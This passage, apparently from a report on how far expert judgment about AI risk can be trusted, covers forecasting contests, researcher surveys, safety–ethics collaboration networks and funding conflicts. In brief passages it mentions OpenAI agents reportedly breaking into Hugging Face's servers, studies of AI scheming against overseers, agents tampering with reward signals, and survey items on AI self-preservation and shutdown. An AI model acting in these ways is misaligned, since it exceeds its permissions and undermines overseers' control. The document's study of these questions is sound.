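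The same experts also expect great benefits from rapid AI progress, so it is hard to dismiss them as seeing only danger. Their median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 is 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

#### AI systems as forecasters

The last column of the table gives the institute's median of forecasts from four leading AI models. The case for taking these forecasts seriously rests on AI's accuracy on short-run questions. In a summer 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question, a difference that Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found could easily be due to chance. But extinction by 2100 is far from a traditional forecasting question,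 and Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional kinds of question.

The models also disagree, with estimates of a catastrophe by 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. Their training data would include much of what both sides have written, so their estimates probably aren't independent of the human dispute. It would be odd to treat their agreement with the pessimists as the view of a separate third camp.

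Human crowds have a similar problem on important subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million forecasts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. They covered periods ranging from hours to years, so the record includes no forecasts about the end of the century.

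A single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, therefore recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that the outcome will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An expert might answer "weak" to both, which would be more useful to a minister than a figure of 5% alone.

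#### What 2030 could settle

The next large group of tournament questions and most questions from the adversarial collaboration resolve in 2030. Superforecasters and experts gave clearly different forecasts on some of them. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, the experts will have been much closer on one of the most important questions about AI progress.

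The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Such an event would frighten many people, but it would be little evidence that either group forecasts better, because both expected it.

Reaching 2030 without a catastrophe won't help the skeptics much either. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of a catastrophe by then at 2% and a skeptic puts it at 0.01%. If none occurs, an outsider who began by trusting them equally should raise their confidence in the skeptic only from 50% to 50.5%.

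## Surveys and publication records: how varied are the views and the collaborations

Tournaments and panels cover a few hundred people whom the organizers chose. An outsider needs surveys to learn how widely AI researchers hold each view, and publication records to learn whether those who disagree ever work together. Both are only indirect evidence of independence, since people can disagree despite learning from the same sources, or agree without sharing any.

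### What different samples believe

In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a small meeting, the Summit on Existential Security. The research organization AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published AI papers in 2023, and its lead researcher, Grace (2025), later defended the methods in *FAQ*. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers an open-ended question instead. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, then answer again. The table also includes Field's survey.

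| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, 2026 | 59 leaders in the field | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six AI venues | Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5% (10% with one wording) |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | More than 4,000 AI researchers | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% named existential risk |
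| Field | 111 AI experts | Are catastrophic risks from AI overstated? | 43% agreed |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 specialists in AI risk | Chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 24 risks | Average above 10% for 18 risks |

The results look contradictory, but both the people and the questions differ, so hardly any of them conflict directly.

People go to the summit because they already think existential risks deserve their time, so a high median is unsurprising. The spread is more informative. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%, so these leaders have not all copied a single number from each other. Part of the spread probably comes from the word "disempowerment". One respondent would not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, and another put extinction itself below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment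 quite likely. The question also didn't mention AI, so answers could include the risk from nuclear war or a pandemic.

The leaders agreed more about what to do. Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. One critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they agreed with one set of ideas, recommended memos in which prominent proponents of those ideas argued for this priority, and then polled them. The organizers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Even so, 43 votes from people who have read so much of the same material are much weaker evidence than 43 independent votes. Another commenter suggested judging such a gathering's diversity by whether the organizers invited the few people most critical of its consensus, rather than by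 its size.

### The 5% median and its critics

News reports in early 2024 widely presented the AI Impacts survey result as showing that researchers believed there was a 5% chance of extinction. The figure is now mainly of historical interest because it predates most of the progress that has surprised forecasters. But the argument about it shows how much a survey's result depends on sampling and wording.

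Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading its questions. He thought many of them reflected the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. Some required respondents to assume that a machine able to outperform humans at every task would eventually exist. He said almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part and regretted it, partly because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

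The assumption about future machines doesn't seem to explain the 5%. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three wordings of its main extinction question, none of which contains that assumption. Two wordings produced a median of 5%. The third, about extinction from human inability to control advanced AI, produced 10%, although this should be no more likely than extinction from AI by any means. Naming a mechanism, as van Erven wanted, may have raised the estimates. The true effect could be small, because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a slight shift in their answers can move the median from 5% to 10%.

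Another study found a larger framing effect. When researchers first showed people examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X", estimates of extinction risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. Grace replies that this result is extreme and that nobody seems to have repeated it. She adds that someone who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Her point about rounding is fair, but it doesn't show that 5% is a considered estimate, and she treats the figures as rough guesses.

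#### Who did not answer

About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took the survey. Suppose that half of those who answered, but only 30% of those who didn't, would put the risk at 5% or more. Then only 33% of everyone contacted would put it that high, and the median for the whole group would be below 5%. The survey alone can't rule this out.

Grace has several reasons to think the bias is small. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of the people who began the survey finished it. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave the same 5% median as everyone else. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave higher estimates but answered less often, so some of the known bias lowers the survey's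 estimates.

This is good evidence that the result did not come from a large group of respondents who were already worried about AI. It is weaker evidence about skeptics who declined to take part, as Dietterich did, because we can learn little about them by comparing respondents with each other. Of the dozen people who explained why they declined the 2024 edition, two expected such research to have consequences they wanted to avoid, such as drawing attention away from present problems.

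Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey's six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. The survey therefore reached the large group of critics who publish at those conferences only if they had also published in one of the six venues.

### Worries and probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities because they think such surveys hide the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science. An open question avoids suggesting extinction to people who weren't thinking of it. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam read and categorized 3,718 answers to such a question by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

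Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers, alignment and control in 4.0%, advanced AI in 2.0% and loss of human agency in 1.0%. An answer could fall under several headings, so at most about 10% of researchers named something close to the AI safety field's main concerns. That is a small minority, though about three times the share who named existential risk.

A 3% share and a 5% median are compatible. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and were certain that AI would spread misinformation, every one of them might name misinformation as their main worry. A survey of probabilities would then give a median of 5%, while a survey of worries would show that nobody prioritizes extinction. So the 3% is poor evidence that researchers consider the risk negligible, though it is good evidence that few treat it as the most important problem with AI.

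Grace puts this sample's response rate at 4% and says the team apparently excluded about a fifth of completed surveys. She runs a competing survey, but the response rate is documented, and such a low rate makes it harder to rule out bias from who chose to answer.

### Catastrophe on a lower threshold

The Delphi figures look far more alarming than anything in the forecasting tournaments. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%. But the study's definition of a catastrophe could be met by a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale harm to something like democracy. The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some kinds of AI-related harm already cost more than that every year. Even with the higher threshold, an expert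 could give a high figure while expecting only financial losses, such as from widespread fraud, and no deaths.

The sample also leans toward concern. The team looked for people who work on identifying, assessing or reducing harms from AI, and each expert rated only the risks they knew well. Some volunteered through a public form. These experts may understand how a harm happens but overestimate how likely it is.

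Combining the 18 risks as if they were independent would be a mistake. If each had a 10% probability, this method would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against such conclusions because the same events could cause several of the harms at once.

The experts mostly placed the expected harm near the middle of the scale but disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They were also divided about priorities. When each could choose three top concerns from 24 risks, the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. This is more variety than one would expect from people who had merely adopted a common list, even though the second and third rounds gave them the chance to conform.

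### Which premises divide people

Field's survey helps to explain why specialists and other AI researchers end up so far apart. The table gives each group's average agreement on the survey's five-point scale:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
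| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The sample includes so few safety researchers that their averages are rough. Still, the groups differ little on whether advanced AI would try to preserve itself, and much more on whether today's methods lead to such systems and whether people could switch them off.

Concern and skepticism also overlap. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

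Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from real disagreement, but unfamiliarity is probably a small part of the explanation. Of the respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But knowing a related term, "instrumental convergence", had a correlation of only 0.23 with disagreeing that people overstate the risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinions. Field also gave people a short passage to read, usually a warning about AI or other technology, and their views barely changed.

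Koçak and colleagues identify the arguments podcast guests relied on. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. The most common optimistic argument, made by 10, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. A person could consistently accept both and worry only about AI in the more distant future. They sorted the arguments on extinction into 70 causal mechanisms, so neither side depends on a single argument. The study can't show how many of the 12 speakers came up with the argument themselves and how many read it in Bostrom.

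Differences in values accounted for only 11.1% of the root disagreements about extinction, less than their share of the premises, so evidence could in principle bring the two sides closer together. In the debate over AI companions, values were behind about a third of the disagreements, though the sample was small. Ethics researchers who call extinction a distraction may also differ from safety researchers in their values, because they disagree about which harms come first. An analysis of optimists and pessimists would largely miss that dispute.

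### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration directly. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics, then used a language model to filter out irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers, of which 45% contained only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms, and 9% both. To map who works with whom, they kept only the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers.

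In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. That sounds like near-total separation, but authors who ignored the divide would also often pick someone from their own side. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with their own side. Those percentages imply that safety researchers make up about 55% of the people in these partnerships. If partners were random, the share of partnerships within one side would be

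0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505

The divide is therefore real, but the right comparison for 83% is about 50%, not zero.

Authors who work on both subjects also complicate the calculation. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had used terms from both lists. The three percentages fit together exactly if every collaboration counts as within safety, within ethics or between the two, but then the calculation would have to leave out these mixed authors or assign each of them to one side. The community seems less divided than the headline figure suggests if half of its regular authors have touched on both subjects, although a single keyword is weak evidence of serious interest.

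Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people hold the two communities together. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, then compared the results with networks in which they had shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random:

| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chains that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
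| Shortest chains that pass through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The bridges are few, but they would be nearly as few if the labels were unrelated to who collaborates with whom. Most co-authorship networks depend on a small number of prolific people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains through the top 1% fell to zero in both the real network and the shuffled ones. The last row is better evidence of a gap because it shows that researchers on opposite sides are harder to reach, though only moderately.

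#### What conference papers leave out

Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, which are papers posted online before or instead of peer review. They had sensible reasons. Many preprints later become conference papers and would have been counted twice, and collecting the rest through authors' contacts would have distorted the network. But the omission affects safety research most. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many alignment researchers publish mainly on preprint servers and the forum LessWrong. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they avoided conferences, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The safety researchers who do attend conferences are probably more outward-looking than the rest, so the true gap may be wider than the study found.

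Co-authorship records also don't show who reads whose work. An ethics researcher may follow every new result on deceptive models without writing a paper with the people who produced it.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the topics of AI ethics and AI safety papers. They took 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so they began with 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers from their earlier review and added 1,397 from laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. One of the two researchers then sorted all the papers by the risks they address, using only titles and abstracts.

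Some subjects belong almost entirely to one side. Only ethics researchers write much about people who cannot challenge an automated decision, and only safety researchers write much about AI agents that tamper with their own reward signals. Both sides share seven concerns, including unreliable benchmarks, malicious use and the difficulty of explaining what a model does, but they ask different questions about them. An ethics researcher may ask whether someone who was refused a loan can understand the reason, while a safety researcher may look inside the model for the circuit that produced the answer.

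The safety and ethics literatures have become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved toward the language of ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may have contributed by making everyone's prose more similar.

#### How people enter the field

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community forms its members' views. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, they argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, long-term thinking and existential risk have merged into one community. They examined career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Each produces claims about AI and recruits people who accept them. A computer science student might join a campus group, read Bostrom, take the forum's career advice and end up at an AI company, relying on the same set of sources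 throughout.

A common cause like this makes people's errors correlate, and no survey of opinions would reveal it. The study shows that such a path exists, but not how many researchers followed it. Ahmed and colleagues also did not examine critics of the safety field in similar depth. Ethics researchers share teachers, conferences and founding texts too, and a comparable study might find that they have just as much in common.

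Transformer reports that safety researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices, homes and relationships, and that many of their organizations depend on the same donors. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods. The closeness can also speed up criticism. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in other fields. Forum discussions can expose a mistake the day someone posts it, if a reader knows enough to notice it.

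### How many people work on what

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the number of full-time workers at organizations that focus on, or contribute significantly to, the safety of artificial general intelligence:

| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Governance, advocacy and other non-technical work | 100 | 500 |

The non-technical side of the field grew much faster than the technical side, from a quarter of the field to almost half. These figures are informed guesses based on staff pages and LinkedIn, and one reader pointed out that dozens of organizations were missing.

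Roytburg and Miller's data contain 9,634 authors whose papers matched only safety terms, which is 16 times the estimate of 600 technical researchers. The figures measure different things because many of these authors wrote a single paper with a student or colleague and then moved on. Many others would call their subject robustness or security and have no particular interest in superintelligence. Deciding whom to count is a practical version of the boundary problem that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe. An outsider asking whether the field is large enough to support several approaches could reasonably start from either figure, and could reach opposite answers depending on which they chose.

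Papers are a better guide to the range of approaches than staff lists. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, safety papers most often concern poor design choices, overfitting and faulty measurements of capability. Many others cover monitoring, changing data, unsafe exploration or loss of control. The ethics papers are more concentrated, with discrimination and exclusion much more common than any other subject. The critics are the less diverse group by this measure, though the result depends on how finely one divides each subject.

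The summit's respondents would steer growth further away from technical work. When asked to pick up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. They may still consider it important, because the question was about where an extra person would add most. Kitcher's planner would ask the same question, and its inclusion in the survey is a sign that at least some leaders explicitly consider the division of labor.

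### Does separation protect independence?

A field that ignores outsiders may repeat their mistakes, but those outsiders can also provide a second opinion. By the earlier formula for the effective number of judges, 60 people whose errors all have a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 3.2 independent ones. If they instead form two groups of 30, with the same correlation inside each group but none between them, each group is worth about 3.1 judges and the two together are worth 6.2. If the correlation between the groups is 0.1, the total is 4.7.

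The two communities' separation could therefore nearly double the value of their agreement, but only if both answer the same question, which they usually don't. Safety researchers estimate the chance of a takeover, while most ethics researchers have no reason to. Their separate judgments are most useful on the concerns they share. If both communities conclude from their own work that a popular benchmark is misleading, an outsider should take that more seriously than the same conclusion from twice as many people in one community.

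Separation does more harm when a community is looking for its own errors. Suppose a typical safety researcher has a 0.5% chance of noticing a flaw in a safety experiment, while an ethics researcher, trained to ask who is missing from the data, has a 5% chance. Ten safety researchers who check the paper will find the flaw about 5% of the time. Replacing two of them with ethics researchers raises this to 13%. Keeping the critics away has no benefit here, although sparse contact can keep a community from settling on a view too early in other cases.

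The two sides could get both benefits by forming their estimates separately and then criticizing each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend a similar approach they call critical bridging, in which people state their disagreements openly and cooperate on shared problems. They contrast it with attacking the other side, ignoring it, or sitting politely on separate panels at the same conference. None of this requires co-authorship, and a hostile but careful reviewer from the other community may improve a paper's reliability more than a friendly co-author would.

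### Common error from shared AI tools

Researchers who never meet may still ask the same language model to summarize the literature, sort their data or review a paper. If the model has a blind spot, their errors will be related even though no person copied another. Many of the studies of opinion and collaboration used such models:

- Field had the model Claude extract the main objections to AI safety from 42 interviews, then turned the top nine into the statements that all respondents rated. Nobody could agree with an objection that Claude had overlooked.
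- Saeri and colleagues used language models to help summarize the experts' comments. Each expert saw summaries of the comments between rounds, so a slanted summary could have nudged the whole panel in one direction. The experts could also read the original comments, which reduces the danger.
- Roytburg and Miller let a language model decide which papers belonged in their network.
- Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the published report on the summit survey, and staff checked its claims.

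This could do the most damage in peer review. Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly hand their reviews to ChatGPT, and that a leading machine learning conference has condemned the practice. Suppose three reviewers each have a 40% chance of missing a serious flaw. If they work independently, all three miss it 6.4% of the time. If they all rely on one model with the same 40% chance of missing it, that rises to 40%. If each relies on the model half of the time, it is 14%, still more than double the rate for independent reviewers. When all three miss the flaw, the editor sees three favorable reviews whether or not the reviewers worked independently.

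Using several models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Koçak and colleagues had models from two companies analyze each argument separately and a third company's model combine the results. Two people then checked 200 of the extracted arguments against what the speakers had said. They found no invented content, and neither had any reservation about 196 of the arguments. They did not check the harder judgment of which disagreements were roots, where models trained on much of the same text might well make the same mistakes.

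Karanam's team tried automated methods on its 3,718 answers, then went back to reading them. The reading took a summer, and one person did most of the sorting, so the categories reflect her judgment. But she is unlikely to have made the same mistakes as a language model.

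## Money, employment and publication incentives

Researchers who use different AI models may still share a funder or an employer, which can also make their errors correlated. Someone whose salary depends on one answer may reach it without being dishonest, for example by checking unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. Every research community has such pressures, so an outsider who dismissed communities for having them would have nobody left to consult.

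The philosopher Miriam Solomon's *Social Empiricism* (2001) starts from this fact. Rolin and Wray (2008), in *Social Empiricism and Science Policy*, explain that Solomon calls anything that influences the direction of research a "decision vector". An empirical decision vector leads people to prefer a theory because of its empirical successes, such as correct predictions. Non-empirical ones include peer pressure, competitiveness, deference to authority and a taste for elegance, and money and jobs clearly belong with them. Solomon doesn't think they are always harmful. The desire for fame can push one scientist toward higher standards and another toward fraud. She therefore judges a community by how these influences are spread:

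- Empirical decision vectors should favor each theory in proportion to its empirical successes.
- Non-empirical decision vectors should be spread equally among the theories that have some empirical success.

An equal spread can help because opposite biases may cancel out. Suppose a company and a nonprofit each run 20 tests on AI models, and half of each organization's results are alarming. The company publishes 90% of its reassuring results and 30% of its alarming ones, while the nonprofit does the reverse. Someone who reads only the company's papers sees nine reassuring results and three alarming ones. Someone who reads both sees twelve of each, which is the true proportion. But the balance also depends on each side's resources. If the company can afford 60 tests, a reader of both sees 30 reassuring results and 18 alarming ones.

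Rolin and Wray object that a good spread isn't enough, because scientists also have a duty to defend or revise their views when challenged. A community that ignored this duty could stay divided without learning anything. They also doubt that anyone could manage the spread, since scientists seldom report their non-empirical reasons and may hide their ties to industry. For example, no science ministry could have adjusted for the religious beliefs of the captain of the *Beagle*, which Solomon lists among the influences on Darwin's acceptance of natural selection.

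This second objection is weaker for money, because grants, jobs and shareholdings often leave public records. But these records show only that someone could have been biased. Evidence of actual bias would be, for example, a suppressed result or a lower standard of proof for welcome conclusions.

### Who pays for AI safety research

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which used the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares it with other funders, using a slightly broader definition:

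| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
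| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |

Many of these figures are estimates, and some money appears in two rows because funders give to each other. At face value, Coefficient's share falls from about 72% to 54%, even though its giving more than doubles. The donors are more concentrated than the list of funds suggests. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is paying the other $34 million. Both are also funding Lightcone Commons.

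Concentrated funding is most likely to distort what people study. Suppose each funder would reject a good but unusual idea 80% of the time. The idea has a 20% chance of finding a backer if there is only one funder, and a 67% chance if five funders judge it independently. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026) cites an analysis of $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2024. Evaluations and benchmarking received 68% of the money, and a researcher with a different plan had few other places to apply. This is good evidence that one funder's priorities shape the field, but it doesn't show that those priorities were wrong. The best split across research topics may be very uneven, as in Kitcher's models.

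A dominant funder could do the job of Kitcher's philosopher-monarch by paying people to work on approaches that scientists seeking credit would neglect. Coefficient does some of this deliberately. One of its teams plans for transformative AI possibly arriving within a few years, while the others hedge across a range of dates. Rolin and Wray's reply to Solomon applies here too, because the people who distribute the money are no less fallible than the scientists who receive it. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman start an institute. This process can get a neglected idea started quickly, but it gives fewer people a chance to object to a bad one.

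Some other funders divide grant decisions among many people even though the money comes from a few donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives around 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants. This adds independent judgment only to the extent that those people think differently from one another.

Money also affects what the field believes by paying for recruitment. Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers and makes small grants to people switching careers. People who think the danger is negligible are unlikely to apply for these grants, so the field can grow much faster than the range of opinion within it.

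Some of the evidence about the field comes from organizations that share a funder. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which criticized AI safety's insularity. It has also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which scored the forecasts of people who worry about AI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone. Neither organization has obviously flattered the field, and Transformer's article is evidence that Coefficient doesn't simply control what the organizations it funds publish. But an outsider shouldn't treat the two as wholly separate checks on the field.

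### Moving between funders, nonprofits and labs

People in AI safety often work for an organization they might later evaluate, fund or ask for money. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and that METR has hired people from Coefficient and Longview. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Coefficient also encourages staff at AI companies to leave and start safety projects, which it may then fund.

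An evaluator who hopes to work at a company might criticize it too gently, and a company employee who hopes for a safety grant might exaggerate the danger. Moving between these jobs also spreads useful knowledge, since someone who has trained large models knows where to look for problems. Transformer's sources said that people generally handle these conflicts in good faith. The evidence so far mostly shows opportunities for bias rather than actual bias.

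The ratings organization SaferAI shows that an opportunity for bias does not necessarily lead to bias. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, its main funder is Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in 2021, and an Anthropic researcher advises it on its ratings method. Yet its ratings have included three downgrades. The newsletter argues that the arrangement is a problem whatever the ratings are, and that the standards used in medicine would require SaferAI to disclose it. That seems right, because readers can't tell from a few harsh ratings whether independent raters would have been harsher, and disclosure takes little effort.

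Outside investigations of AI companies depend on the same donors. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research after its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. Redwood is a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Its chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, defends paying for such work, arguing that governments move slowly and nobody should want the companies to regulate themselves.

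Coefficient's fortune came from Facebook, but future donors may make theirs from AI. One projection puts the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion, enough for $37 billion a year at a 10% payout. TNW warns that the budget for checking AI companies would then rise and fall with those companies' valuations. Investigators funded this way would have a reason to avoid findings that might sharply lower a company's share price, whereas the usual complaint is that safety organizations profit from alarm.

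Some funders have tried to limit these conflicts. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. When Coefficient invests in for-profit AI companies, it now donates the shares immediately as standard practice, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient has supported that charity for 15 years, so it may still be glad if the shares do well, but it can't use the proceeds itself. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. A promise to give money away later does less to limit the conflict, because a founder who wants to do a great deal of good with the shares still has a reason to want a high price.

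### Rewards for alarming and fashionable results

A paper is more interesting if it reports that a model deceives its overseers, so researchers who study "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, may read too much into ambiguous behavior. A paper quoted in Transformer compares this work to research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists saw more in the animals' signs than was there. It also notes that most claims about scheming came from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon.

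This criticism combines two kinds of evidence. The authors knew each other and were already worried, which shows only that they could have been biased. If they chose a sinister explanation in their papers when an innocent one fitted the results equally well, that would be evidence that they were biased. The critics still take scheming seriously as a risk and ask for more careful experiments.

Fashion can affect which topics researchers choose even when every result is sound. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal circuits) "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more mundane explanation, that students need advisers and funders need people to give grants to. Google DeepMind has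 pulled back from some of its work in this area. Hendrycks's organization has other priorities and competes for resources, which gives him an interest in making this criticism, though it could still be correct.

The priority rule makes researchers more likely to follow fashion, because newcomers can more easily be first to a result in a young subject than in an old one. But many people join AI safety because they think the problem is extremely important, and some will give up an easy paper to work on something more useful, though nobody has measured how many.

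### Pressures inside AI companies

AI companies control who can study their most advanced models and what their own researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's publication review was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and few were about whether it was right. A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

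A double standard like that is evidence of bias, although the evidence for it here is anonymous testimony. It directly affects what gets published, and it indirectly affects what gets studied because people avoid projects they don't expect to get through review. Readers can't correct for the missing papers because nobody outside the company knows how many there are. Even an honest paper may mislead if the company would have held back the opposite result. Review also has legitimate purposes, such as protecting users' data or keeping attack instructions out of print, so its existence alone is little evidence of bias.

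Tobacco companies once simply denied danger, but leaders of AI companies often warn that AI could be catastrophic and then present their own firm as the one that will build it safely. Transformer calls this "safety-washing". Commercial pressure could make a company exaggerate distant risks, since talk of an enormously powerful future technology may attract investors, and understate present ones, since evidence that its current product misbehaves may drive away customers.

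Employees with shares have a similar interest in their company's success. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit two months before his equity vested and warned that the labs were gambling with human survival. Giving up the money is good evidence that he believed the warning, but only weak evidence that it was correct.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

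OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publicly say what information was involved.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident for the company. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about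 safety.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treats the firings as a dispute about how staff may work with outside evaluators. Even a company that took safety very seriously would need rules about sensitive information, and one that wanted to punish criticism could use them as a pretext. The public facts fit both explanations, so the case is poor evidence about OpenAI's motives.

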